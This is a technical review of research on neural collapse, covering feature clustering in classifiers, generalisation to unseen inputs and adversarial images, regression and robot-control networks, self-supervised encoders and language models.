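In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) study the structure of the remaining variation separately from its size. For each class, they compute the correlation between every pair of units in a layer across the images of that class. Correlation divides out the scale of each unit, so it can reveal structure even when the features barely vary. They then split each class at random into two halves and compare the halves' correlation patterns. For this comparison, they use the strongest correlations that connect all the units without forming a loop, sorted by size.

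The networks were MLPs with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units, trained on four datasets using squared error. The table describes the last hidden layer before and after training. The table's last column divides the difference between two halves of one class by the difference between classes, so a higher value means less stable patterns.

| Dataset | NC1 | Relative difference between halves |
|---|---|---|
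| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.01 → 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 0.03 → 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 0.11 → 0.28 |

As the features of each class gathered together, the correlations among units became less stable. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto describe this as rising within-class variability, but it is the correlation pattern that varies more, not the features. The correlations may have become less stable because the remaining variation depended increasingly on individual images rather than on properties that many images share, which would make that variation less useful to a probe. The experiment cannot confirm this, because sorting the correlations discards which units they connect, and nobody probed these features for a nuisance variable.

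Some of the effect comes from dead units, which output zero for every image of a class. By the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the last layer was dead for a typical class, and most of these units still responded to other classes. A constant output has no defined correlation, so Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set the correlation to zero. When they kept only units that were dead for fewer than 20% of classes, the instability remained on the three smaller tasks. On CIFAR-100 this left 161 of the 4,096 units, too few for a reliable result. The correction also keeps units that respond to only a few images in a class, and those images could determine the units' correlations.

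All the networks were ReLU MLPs trained with squared error, and each training run used only one random split into halves. The link with collapse is only a correlation, and it is weak on CIFAR-100 (−0.21, against about −0.9 on the other datasets). Even if the pattern holds more widely, it is compatible with recovering CIFAR-10's original classes, because a distinction such as airplane or dog can stay readable along one direction while most of the correlations among thousands of units become unstable.

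## Whether the contraction holds for unseen inputs

Nearly all the measurements of collapse so far come from images the network trained on, but anyone who relies on an encoder to ignore a background will give it new images. For the network that tells cows from camels, a new image could be another photograph of a cow, a photograph of a goat, or a cow photograph altered by fog or an attacker. Training fits the weights only to the training images, so the features could contract for new photographs of cows and still spread widely for goats or for cows in fog.

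### Fresh images of trained classes

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran define what collapse on fresh images would mean. Let h_t(x) be the features of image x after t training steps on n images. Training collapse is the NC1 property in the limit as t goes to infinity, and they propose two versions of it for fresh images:

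- Weak test collapse: h_t(x) approaches one of C points, which may be the wrong one for x.
- Strong test collapse: h_t(x) approaches the point of the class that x most probably belongs to.

Both versions have to hold for every n, however small, which makes the strong version unrealistic. A network trained on ten photographs would have to sort new ones as well as any classifier could. The weak version is possible in principle, since someone could add layers that replace the features with a code for the predicted class. But an ordinary network is unlikely to map a continuous range of images onto a few points.

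Hui and colleagues measure collapse by dividing the total variance within classes by the total variance between class means. For the weak version of collapse, they replace the class means with the centres that k-means finds in the test features. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps, about 205 passes through the data, without augmentation. The ratio approached zero on the training images, but neither version of it did on the test images. Across five datasets and three types of network, the spread of the test features never became negligible.

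Some of this spread simply reflects mistakes. Suppose every fresh image lands exactly on +1 or −1, and a share e of each class lands on the wrong point. Each class then has variance 4e(1 − e), and the class means are 2(1 − 2e) apart, so

CDNV = e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)²

If every image lies on one of two points but 5% lie on the wrong one, the CDNV is still 0.059. Such errors can't explain all the spread in the ResNet-18, because the weak version of collapse, which doesn't depend on the labels, failed there too.

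Hui and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000 and stopped training at the same loss each time. With more images, the test features spread less and the training features spread more. A lower NC1 on the training set therefore doesn't reliably indicate tighter features on unseen images. Training and test features can also have similar spread, as on the spurious-feature benchmarks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), where standard training produced little collapse.

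### Exact and approximate collapse

Galanti and colleagues, in the paper that introduced CDNV, argue that collapse does carry over to fresh images. Write V(S_i, S_j) for the CDNV of the training images of two classes, and V(P_i, P_j) for its value over all the images that the same source could produce. They prove that, with high probability,

V(P_i, P_j) ≤ (V(S_i, S_j) + B)(1 + A)²

A is the error in estimating the two class means from the training images, divided by the distance between the means. B is the combined error in the means and in the average squared length of the features, divided by the squared distance between the means. The inequality holds because a variance is the average squared length minus the squared length of the mean. If both quantities are nearly the same for training and fresh images, the variance is too.

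For ReLU networks with bounded weights, these errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class. The bound is therefore small only if there are many images per class and the class means stay well apart. For example, if the training features have collapsed completely, so that V(S_i, S_j) = 0, and A = 0.1 and B = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 × 1.21 = 0.0605. It can then fall only if A or B does.

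Much of the disagreement comes from this remainder. Hui and colleagues ask whether the spread disappears when training continues forever on a fixed number of images, while Galanti and colleagues ask whether it becomes small as the number of images grows. Larger training sets reduce test spread, which is consistent with the bound. Han, Papyan and Donoho took a middle position when interviewed for AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), saying that collapse does occur on test data, "but at a much slower rate".

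The theory gives little information about how small the spread becomes in a given network. Sakamoto and Sato prove a similar bound in which the gap between training and population variance also shrinks as 1/√m. But their bound includes a complexity measure that multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer. For ten layers that can each double their input, the product is 1,024, so the guarantee can become weaker with depth. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge in their study of effective depth that test error bounds based on such measures are often too loose to be useful. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that approximate collapse and low test error occur together, but only for well-separated data.

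Collapse on the training set does not guarantee generalisation to unseen inputs. The effective-depth study cites experiments by Mixon and colleagues in which networks collapsed on randomly labelled images, even though no network can predict random labels for new images better than chance.

No deployed network trains forever, so approximate collapse is the more relevant kind for someone who wants an encoder to ignore the background. But it allows a faint background signal that can still be read from the features, like the ±0.001 in the earlier example. The bound also covers only new images from the same source as the training images. If nearly all the training cows stood on grass, the bound guarantees little about a cow in a car park, because such images contribute almost nothing to the average.

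### Classes the network never saw

Galanti and colleagues extend their argument to new classes by treating whole classes as if they were data points. If the training classes and the new classes come from the same distribution of classes, the expected CDNV of two new classes is at most the average CDNV of the training classes plus terms of order

p/(√l Δ²)

Here p is the number of features, l is the number of training classes and Δ is the smallest distance between the feature means of any two possible classes. Increasing l from 5 to 60 reduces these terms only by a factor of about 3.5.

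The assumption about Δ requires the encoder to keep new classes apart, which is part of what the result is supposed to show. An encoder trained on cows and camels may give two kinds of flower almost the same mean. Galanti and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees the separation, but expect it for encoders with many features that resemble random maps.

They then connect CDNV to few-shot learning, in which a new classifier has only a few labelled examples of each new class. If it assigns each image to the nearest class mean, estimated from n examples per class, its expected error with k classes is at most

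16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n)

With five classes and five examples of each, the bound is 76.8V. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time, so it is informative only if V is below about 0.0104. Stronger assumptions about the shape of the feature clouds give much better bounds.

To test the theory, they trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and measured CDNV on others. As the number of training classes grew, CDNV fell on the new classes and few-shot accuracy rose. But CDNV was still large on the new classes compared with the training classes on every dataset except EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters. The table gives the accuracy of their best version, a 28-layer wide ResNet with a new linear readout, on tasks with five new classes.

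| Dataset | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 61.27% | 74.74% |
| CIFAR-FS | 72.37% | 82.94% |
| FC-100 | 45.81% | 56.85% |

These results are far better than the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy this high does not require tight clusters, as the first cow and camel example showed. CIFAR-FS and FC-100 both split the classes of CIFAR-100 into training and new classes, but CIFAR-FS splits them at random while FC-100 keeps related classes on the same side. The random split fits the assumption of a shared distribution better, and accuracy is about 26 percentage points higher on CIFAR-FS. The new classes in FC-100 also resemble each other more, which may explain part of that gap.

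Hui and colleagues argue that full collapse would make features worse for other tasks. If a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and maps every image to one of two points, any classifier that uses these features can predict at most two of the ten classes, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%.

Researchers trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, saved it at different stages and retrained each saved network to recognise all eight classes. They did the same with an MLP that first sorted MNIST digits into odd and even. In both cases, networks whose features had collapsed more on the training data reached lower accuracy on the second task. But the more collapsed networks had generally trained for longer, which may itself have made them harder to retrain. Retraining also changed the whole network, so the final accuracy does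 not show what the collapsed features contained.

The 20% ceiling applies only to exact collapse. Yang and colleagues trained a network on merged labels, and although its features nearly collapsed, they still separated the original classes, even on test images.

### What an attack does to the clusters

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG11 and a ResNet18 for 400 passes through the training data, long enough for the training features to collapse, then attacked the training images. In the main experiments, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range.

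The attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the features of the attacked images, grouped by their true class, no longer formed tight clusters or a simplex. The features of an attacked image moved close to the direction of the wrong class's mean, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". When they chose the wrong class in advance, so that every class lost and gained the same number of images, the means of the attacked images' features again had nearly equal angles between them. But the means varied in length, and the features around them did not collapse.

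Random noise of about the same size had almost no effect on the collapse. The encoder therefore contracts most small changes to its training images, but greatly amplifies a few that an attacker can find. A low NC1 does not rule this out, because it is an average over images without the attacker's change.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, changes this result. The features of clean and attacked training images then form two coinciding simplices, although those of the attacked images spread more widely around the means. The effect carries over poorly to unseen images. Accuracy on attacked test images stayed below 40%, their features formed no simplex, and test features collapsed even less than under standard training.

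Collapse is not necessary for robustness either. Su and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's output probabilities for clean and attacked versions of an image. This encourages the outputs to stay the same but allows the features to vary. These networks fitted both terms of their loss, but their within-class spread was roughly ten times that of the adversarially trained networks, and no simplex formed.

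The layer-by-layer results suggest that depth does not always add invariance. In the early layers of the standard networks, attacked images were as clustered as clean ones, and the nearest-mean rule classified about 40% of them correctly. The later layers were less robust. But the attacks targeted the final output, so an attack aimed at an early layer would probably reduce accuracy there too.

### Corruption, background and viewpoint

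*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) provides the closest recent measurement for ordinary image changes. The paper reports CDNV at each layer of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measured on test images with severe corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. The last layer before the readout was still the most collapsed, so classes continued to tighten with depth relative to the distances between them.

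This does not mean that the features ignored the corruption. If fog shifts all the cows together, CDNV computed on foggy images alone stays the same. Uselis and Oh also measured how far features move, using

sensitivity = |1 − D(train, test)/D(train, train)|

where D is the mean squared distance between the features of two sets of images. The last layer generally had higher sensitivity than the layers before it. Training collapse could produce this result by itself, however, because it makes the denominator small. If D rises from 0.01 to 0.02 in the last layer, the sensitivity is 1, but if it rises from 1 to 1.1 in an earlier layer, the sensitivity is only 0.1.

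Another of their measures avoids this problem by comparing the distribution of each feature's values on clean and corrupted validation images. The network had not trained on either set. The distributions generally differed more in the last layer than in the intermediate layers. A probe trained on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also did better on an earlier layer than on the last one (75.3% against 69.9%). So the last layer can form tighter classes and still respond more strongly to corruption.

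Raw variance would be a misleading substitute, because features can show less of some kinds of variation under corruption even as the classes become harder to tell apart. *Mint* (2025) analyses how corruption changes feature variances in vision-language models, which learn to match images with text. In its simplified setting, corruption adds components that grow with severity, and the network then rescales each feature vector to length 1. The rescaling shrinks both the distance between class means and the original variation. Dividing the within-class variance by the squared distance cancels the rescaling, and the resulting ratio grows with the noise.

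These measurements also require labels, which a deployed network usually lacks. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) therefore extends the idea of collapse to single images, and uses it to analyse mistakes on shifted data. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how within-class spread changes when only the background or only the viewpoint changes. The corruption results cannot substitute for such a measurement, because blur and noise degrade the cow itself, whereas a new background can leave every pixel of the cow unchanged.

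## Collapse in regression and control

A classifier's labels group many images into one class, which gives their features a common point to move towards. A network that steers a car outputs continuous values, such as speed and steering angle, so it has no classes. Its features can still gather in a subspace with about as many dimensions as the target. If that subspace held only the information needed to predict the target, a change in lighting that should not affect the steering would not change the features.

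### What collapses when the target is a number

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, call this pattern neural regression collapse. Each input has a target y made of n numbers, and the readout predicts it as Wh + b, where W has n weight vectors as its rows. They define three conditions:

- NRC1: the features approach the subspace spanned by their own first n principal components. The measure is the average of ‖h̃ − Ph̃‖², where h̃ is a feature vector scaled to length 1 and P projects it onto that subspace.
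- NRC2: the features approach the subspace spanned by the rows of W, measured in the same way.
- NRC3: WWᵀ becomes proportional to Σ^(1/2) − γ^(1/2) I. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the targets and γ is a constant between zero and its smallest eigenvalue. The angles between the readout's weight vectors then reflect the correlations between the targets. If the targets are uncorrelated, the weight vectors are perpendicular.

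NRC2 matters most for nuisance variables. If a feature vector lies exactly in the span of the rows of W, and the rows are independent, then

h = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(ŷ − b)

where ŷ is the network's prediction. The prediction then determines the features completely, so functional and representational invariance coincide. If the lighting does not change the predicted steering angle, it does not change the features either. NRC1 alone guarantees nothing of the kind, because the n widest directions could include the lighting.

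Andriopoulos and colleagues trained MLPs to imitate experts controlling three simulated robots. They also trained ResNets on two versions of a driving dataset and on photographs of faces, where the target was the person's age. The targets had one to three dimensions. On all six datasets, all three measures fell towards zero, and the features varied widely in n directions but hardly at all in others. Each input in the robot datasets is 8 to 11 numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, so there is no scenery to ignore. The driving and face images contain scenery, but the researchers did not track how it or the lighting affected the features.

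### The role of weight decay

The unconstrained features model gives much the same result here as for classifiers. With the readout fixed and large features penalised, the best features are a linear function of the target y. Two photographs of a road that call for the same speed and steering angle therefore get the same features, whatever the weather. Without the penalties, and leaving out the constant b, Andriopoulos and colleagues prove that the best solutions are

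h = W⁺y + (I − W⁺W)z

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W and z can be anything. The second term lies in the directions that the readout ignores, so the features could store the weather there at any strength.

Their experiments agree with the model. Networks trained without weight decay did not collapse, while a small amount of weight decay was enough to produce all three conditions. They conclude that regularisation causes collapse. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that collapse could be universal in deep learning.

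Too much regularisation removes useful variation as well. Let c be the product of the penalties on the features and the readout. In the model, the optimum drops every principal direction of the targets whose variance is below c and predicts the average there. For Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the targets are the correct joint movements, which vary along two principal directions. The smaller of the two variances is 0.0097. If both penalties were 0.1, c would be 0.01, and the network would lose the direction with the smaller variance.

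### Collapse in earlier layers

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the idea to every layer. For a target with t dimensions, it calls a layer collapsed when four conditions hold:

- The noise component, which is the share of the features' variance outside their top t principal directions, is close to zero.
- The features align with the targets. The measure is centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and overall scale.
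- The directions in which the features vary most match the directions that the layer's weights amplify most.
- A linear regression from the layer's features predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

The first condition shows only that a layer has low rank. Suppose the features of a steering network have two uncorrelated coordinates, one for the steering angle with variance 1 and one for the lighting with variance 99. With a single target, the noise component is 1/100, so the layer appears to have collapsed. But the remaining direction corresponds to the lighting and has zero alignment with the steering angle, a case the second condition rules out.

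The study trained eight-layer MLPs on the three robot datasets and on SGEMM, a dataset of running times for matrix multiplication on graphics processors. It also trained a ResNet-18 on the driving images and a ResNet-34 on the faces. In each network, several layers near the output met the conditions, including the last. The study used the noise component to find the first collapsed layer, and the other three conditions generally held from that layer on.

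On the driving images, networks with too little weight decay kept a large noise component despite low training and test losses. On SGEMM, the noise component approached zero even without weight decay, and only the alignment between features and weights required it. The study's conclusion that weight decay is necessary therefore holds for the full pattern, but not always for the low rank.

The study defines a collapsed layer as one that "exclusively contains information about the target", but its measures can't establish that. They compare the sizes of different kinds of variation, and even a small variation can carry readable information. Under the study's own bound, if the first two conditions each fall short of perfection by 0.01, the part of the features that the targets don't linearly explain can still have 20% of the features' overall magnitude, which is ample to encode the lighting.

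SGEMM's four targets are repeated measurements of the same running time, so they vary almost entirely along one direction. The collapsed features did too. The study takes this as a sign that the network learned the structure of the task instead of memorising it. However, in the unconstrained features model, the features are a linear function of the training targets, so they would have the same low rank even if the network had only memorised those targets.

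### When compression helps and when it harms

Rank can also miss compression. A curve drawn on a sheet of paper needs two principal components, but a single number, the distance along the curve, locates any point on it. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, therefore measure intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point. For each feature vector, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly on that small scale and the intrinsic dimension is d, the ratio exceeds μ with probability

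μ^(−d)

Half of the ratios exceed 2 when d = 1, but fewer than 2% do when d = 6, so we can infer the dimension from the ratios.

They compared the dimension of the features with that of the targets in networks that differed in weight decay and width. Whether further compression helped depended on which was larger and on the data:

| Dimension of features | Data | Effect of further compression on test error |
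|---|---|---|
| Below that of targets | Any | Increases it |
| Above that of targets | Few examples or noisy targets | Reduces it until the dimensions are about equal |
| Above that of targets | Many examples and clean targets | Increases it |

The first row follows from geometry, because a smooth readout cannot turn one coordinate into every combination of speed and steering angle. In one network for Halfcheetah, a running robot, the features had a dimension of only 3.6, while the correct actions had a dimension of 5.27. When features have more dimensions than the targets, they can fit accidental details of the training set, which does the most harm when there are few examples. For the robot tasks, "few" meant 1,000 examples and "many" meant 20,000.

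With mild weight decay, MLPs with more hidden layers had features of lower dimension. In the deepest Halfcheetah networks, which had five hidden layers, the feature dimension could fall below that of the targets, so extra depth can remove variation that the task needs.

One experiment comes close to testing whether compression discards incidental detail. An ImageNet-trained network computed the targets from CIFAR-10 images, so they reflected each image's colour, lighting and background as well as its subject. Test error was lowest when the features and targets had about the same dimension. Andriopoulos and colleagues explain that networks with higher-dimensional features fitted details of individual images that did not carry over to new ones. But they did not check which details the compression removed. Lighting also affected the targets, so it was not strictly a nuisance variable.

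The intrinsic-dimension study's finding that collapsed regression networks do worse seems to contradict *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, which says that collapse promotes generalisation. But *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports a small gap between training and test loss, whereas the intrinsic-dimension study compares test errors across networks. A network that fits its training data poorly can have a small gap and still make large errors on new data. NRC1 collapse also need not be harmful, because features can lie in an n-dimensional subspace and still keep all the information needed to predict the targets.

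The intrinsic-dimension study does not fully isolate the effect of dimension. Most of its networks differ in weight decay, which can worsen predictions in other ways, and the study used one random seed per setting.

### What an encoder learns from a robot's demonstrations

The intrinsic-dimension study includes a task closer to that of an agent with a camera. In Cheetah-run, a network takes three consecutive video frames of a simulated running robot and outputs six control values. The robot ran best when the features had about the same dimension as the expert's actions. However, these features came from the end of a policy head, three hidden layers that convert the image encoder's output into actions. They could contain little except the action even if the encoder's output also contained information about the scenery.

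In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2025) measured the output of the image encoder. In their main task, planar pushing, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. A person demonstrated the task 500 times in simulation, and the network learned to imitate the actions. The encoder was either a ResNet or a pretrained vision transformer called DINOv2. In the best networks, the decoder was a diffusion model, which produces actions by gradually removing noise.

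Continuous actions have no built-in classes, so Qi and colleagues defined some. They described the target's pose relative to the block by its horizontal offset x, vertical offset y and rotation θ. The signs of these numbers give eight classes, such as "push southwest and rotate counter-clockwise". A second version based the classes on the movement that the expert's next actions produced. With either version, CDNV fell during training and the class means became more symmetric. The same happened in a block-stacking task.

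They call this neural collapse, but the features were still far from collapsed. With DINOv2, the CDNV for the first version of the classes fell from about 13 to about 6, so the average variance within a class was still several times the squared distance between class means. For block stacking, the CDNV ended near 60.

Some spread is unavoidable because each class contains many different poses. If the features were simply x, y and θ, each spread evenly from −1 to 1, every class would have a variance of 3 × 1/12 = 0.25. The means of two classes that differ in k signs would be a squared distance of k apart, giving a CDNV of 0.25/k, or about 0.17 averaged over all pairs. An encoder that recorded only the relative pose in this way would have a CDNV about 35 times lower than the DINOv2 encoder's. Poses that cluster near the goal, or a curved encoding, would raise the 0.17 figure. Some of the remaining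 variation is also useful, since the robot has to know where its pusher is. Still, the clusters do not show that the encoder discarded everything except the pose.

Qi and colleagues also grouped the actions with k-means. CDNV for those groups rose during training, which they count as evidence against collapse by action. But it rose only to about 3, lower than the CDNV for the pose classes through most of training. The pose classes describe how the features changed during training, but it is not clear that they best describe the final features.

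### Pretraining towards clusters

Qi and colleagues then used the clusters as a training target. With only 100 demonstrations, they trained a ResNet encoder for 50 passes to reduce CDNV and make the class means more symmetric, then trained the encoder and decoder together for another 50. The baseline trained both together for 100 passes. They tested the networks on four letter-shaped blocks, scoring the share of the target area each block covered at the end. Pretraining raised the score by 10 to 35 percentage points, for example from 0.423 to 0.769 on the letter O.

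This is a large gain, but clustering may not be the reason. Pretraining required the true pose of the block, which the baseline never received during training. An encoder trained to predict the pose directly might have improved as much. In tests with a real robot, pretraining raised successes from 5 to 8 out of 10 in a clean scene, and from 6 to 9 out of 10 in a scene with 11 distracting objects and two paintings. Ten trials is a small sample, and the robot had also trained in the cluttered scene.

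Features also clustered in simulation despite a messy tabletop background, with CDNV falling during training. In another experiment, the network learned five pushing tasks in turn that differed in the block's colour and shape and in the distracting objects. After each change, performance and clustering improved in the new setting, but performance dropped in the old one. An encoder that ignored colour and distractors would have had less to relearn, although the changes in shape can explain some of the relearning. None of these experiments tested invariance directly by comparing images with the same pose that differed only in lighting, texture or background.

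### Agents that learn from reward

The robots above learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, so the data change as its behaviour changes. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for "action collapse", in which the features of all states with the same best action gather at one point. They studied policy gradient methods, which make actions more probable when they lead to high reward. The loss in these methods resembles a classifier's cross-entropy, with actions as labels and each example weighted by its expected reward.

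Action collapse appeared in a very small grid world where the agent explored every state, each action was best in the same number of states, and training sampled all states equally often. It also appeared in Car-Racing, a driving game, but not in the video games Breakout and Pong. Zhou and colleagues attribute its absence in realistic settings to incomplete exploration and unequal numbers of examples.

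The negative result is limited evidence about nuisance variables. Zhou and colleagues did not report mean features for Breakout and Pong, because the agents' features in those games vary continuously and could be sampled indefinitely. The evidence against collapse there therefore comes from the readout weights, which did not become symmetric. The comparison of Adam and AdamW showed that a classifier's features can cluster tightly even when the readout does not align with them. The features of Pong states that share a best action may or may not have clustered.

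Zhou and colleagues also prove that action collapse is optimal if the readout is fixed in the symmetric arrangement, even when some actions have far more examples than others. Their proof treats the features as free variables, so it again leaves out the image. In their experiments, fixing the readout this way increased rewards across more than ten environments. This training method is promising, but higher rewards do not show that the agents ignored irrelevant details.

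### Losing rank is a different collapse

Researchers in reinforcement learning also use "collapse" for a loss of rank across all of an agent's features. This can accompany a loss of plasticity, in which the agent gradually gets worse at learning from new experience. The two kinds of collapse are easy to confuse because both reduce the number of directions the features span. Complete action collapse with four actions leaves at most four points, which span at most three directions. But features can also lose rank without grouping states by action, for example by falling onto a single line that mixes states calling for different actions.

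Low rank can hinder learning because, as in classifiers, it limits the rank of the weight updates. Action collapse might hinder learning in the same way if a new task required distinctions that the old one did not. Qi and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their five pushing tasks, where the network scored about 70% each time. However, its features were only loosely clustered and it learned by imitation, so we can infer little from this result about an agent whose features have fully collapsed.

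### What this means for an agent's observations

According to regression theory, an agent's last features depend only on the predicted action at full collapse, so they might ignore other details of its observations. But the prediction may depend on the wrong detail. If a driving network has learned to brake for shadows, its features will differ between a shadowed road and a sunlit one even at full collapse.

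The evidence for such collapse is also strongest near the action output and weakest at the camera encoder, where a designer would most want to know whether the agent has discarded information about the scenery. An agent may need its encoder for more than choosing the next action. Two positions in a game can call for the same move even though one is winning and the other is nearly lost. An encoder that also predicts future reward has to represent them differently, so action collapse would remove information the agent needs.

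## Collapse in self-supervised and language models

Many widely used encoders are trained without class labels or expert actions. Self-supervised image encoders learn from unlabelled images, and language models learn to predict the next token in a text. People use the resulting features for many other tasks, and the features are useful partly because they keep more information about the input than one task would need.

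### Collapse along a single line

Self-supervised training replaces labels with a task that needs only the images. SimCLR trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar features to different images. MAE hides three quarters of each image and trains the network to fill in the missing patches. VICReg makes the features of two altered copies of an image match, but penalises features that vary too little across images. None of these tasks rewards an encoder for mapping all images of cows to one point. Even so, a classifier trained on the frozen features often works well with only a few labelled examples.

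Luthra and colleagues explain this with directional CDNV, the variance of a class along the line joining two class means, divided by the squared distance d² between those means. In the first cow and camel example, directional CDNV is 0.0025, compared with an ordinary CDNV of 1.0025, because it leaves out the background.

The nearest-mean rule mistakes a cow for a camel only if the cow's features lie more than halfway along the line towards the camel mean. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with a given variance can stray that far in one direction. If V_d is the directional CDNV, the error is at most

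4V_d / (1 + 4V_d) ≤ 4V_d

For the cows and camels, that is about 1%. The factor of 4 is the best possible for a bound that uses only the variance, because some distributions come arbitrarily close to the bound.

### Why the background still matters with few examples

This limit assumes that the classifier uses the true class means. With few labelled examples, it has to estimate them, and the background can cause mistakes. Suppose the only labelled cow stands on grass, with features (1, 2), and the only labelled camel stands on sand, with features (−1, −2). A new cow on sand has features near (1, −2). Its squared distance is about 16 from the labelled cow and 4 from the labelled camel, so the nearest-mean rule classifies it as a camel. With one random example per class, the two examples have different backgrounds half the time, and the rule then misclassifies half of all new images. The expected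 error is therefore 25%, compared with almost zero for the true means.

The few-shot bound that Luthra and colleagues prove includes this cost. For two classes with equal variance and m ≥ 10 examples of each, the expected error is at most

4V_d + (√E₁ + √E₂ + √E₃)²

E₁ = (4V² + V)/m, E₂ = V/m, E₃ = (Θ + 2(m − 1)V²)/m³

Here V is the ordinary CDNV without the 2 in its denominator, so it is 2.005 in the example. Θ is the average fourth power of the distance from the class mean, summed over the classes and divided by d⁴. It accounts for rare features far from the mean. The first term doesn't depend on the number of examples m, while the rest shrinks as m grows. For the cows and camels, the bound is 36% with 100 examples per class, 4.3% with 1,000 and 1.3% with 10,000. The actual error with 100 examples would be close to zero, so the bound can be very loose.

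The bound did better in tests on real encoders. Luthra and colleagues used frozen encoders, including the image-text model CLIP, to classify images from random pairs of classes in mini-ImageNet, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. With a moderate number of examples, the bound fell below the 50% error of random guessing, while an earlier bound based on directional CDNV stayed above it. The vision-only encoders had already trained on ImageNet without labels, so these tests show that few labels can be enough, but they don't show whether the features work for unfamiliar kinds of image.

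### What remains in the other directions

Luthra and colleagues also trained four self-supervised encoders on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 passes and used the labels only to measure the features. Directional CDNV fell from roughly 0.5–2 to roughly 0.03–0.125, while ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and in some cases rose temporarily. They found the same contrast after grouping the hundred classes into ten broad ones, such as birds and dogs.

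The classes contract clearly but only partially, so "collapse" is a strong word for this. At the final values, the standard deviation of a class along the line between the means is still 18% to 35% of the distance between them, compared with 5% in the cow and camel example. With that much spread, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the error for a pair is below about 11% to 33%.

Substantial variance also remained in the other directions throughout training. Other tasks can use that variance, which may help explain why most of the pretrained networks that Harun and colleagues tested, some of them self-supervised, had hardly any tunnel. Galanti (2026), a co-author of the work, says in an explanation of it, *Directional Neural Collapse*, that such directions often reflect style, pose or background.

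Luthra and colleagues generated small synthetic images that varied independently in colour, shape, size and background style, and trained a ResNet-18 on them without labels. For each property, they computed the directions between the mean features of images with different values of that property. Directions for different properties overlapped considerably before training and became nearly perpendicular during training.

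They also prove that low directional CDNV forces this separation. For two independent properties that each split the images in half, with equal distances between their means, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is at most

2√V_d

At 0.0025, the cosine between the directions cannot exceed 0.1, so they are at least 84° apart. If they overlapped more, changing the background would move the features along the animal direction and increase the variance along it. The theorem assumes that the properties are independent, so it does not apply to a spurious feature.

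The experiment does not measure how strongly the encoder represented background style, because the calculation scales every direction to length 1. But it gives no evidence that the encoder erased background style. Galanti suggests that directional collapse is a broad consequence of learning invariances. This is plausible only for functional invariance, and even then it does not fit MAE well, because MAE's training rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps to reconstruct the background.

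### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its encoder turns the preceding text, called the context, into a feature vector, and a linear readout gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Each token is therefore a class made up of the contexts it follows. "The farmer milked the" and "In the field stood a" belong to the same class if "cow" comes next in both. Within-class variability is the spread among the feature vectors of contexts in the same class.

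In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) point out that language modelling breaks all the usual conditions for neural collapse. Their training data, TinyStories, is a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It contains 29,233 different tokens, and a simplex with that many corners needs 29,232 dimensions, but their widest model has only 1,024 features. The classes also vary greatly in size. A token follows about 16,000 contexts on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. And language models usually make only a few passes through their data, so training stops long before they fit every example.

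The remaining condition, that similar inputs should have the same label, fails in language modeling. Over half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of these continue with a comma. The encoder gives identical contexts identical features, so the same point belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of other tokens. Those classes cannot collapse to separate points, no matter how long the model trains.

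### Collapse measures in TinyStories models

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, varying width, depth, training time and weight decay. Their measure of within-class variability fell sharply as models grew and trained for longer, and it closely tracked validation loss, the prediction error on text held back from training. The nearest-mean rule also agreed more often with the readout. The class means spread more evenly in all directions, as far as the limited number of features allowed, but the readout weights did not align with them.

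Increasing width reduced the variability more than increasing depth did. If compression came mainly from adding layers, depth should have had the larger effect. Stronger weight decay also brought the models closer to collapse, as it did in image classifiers.

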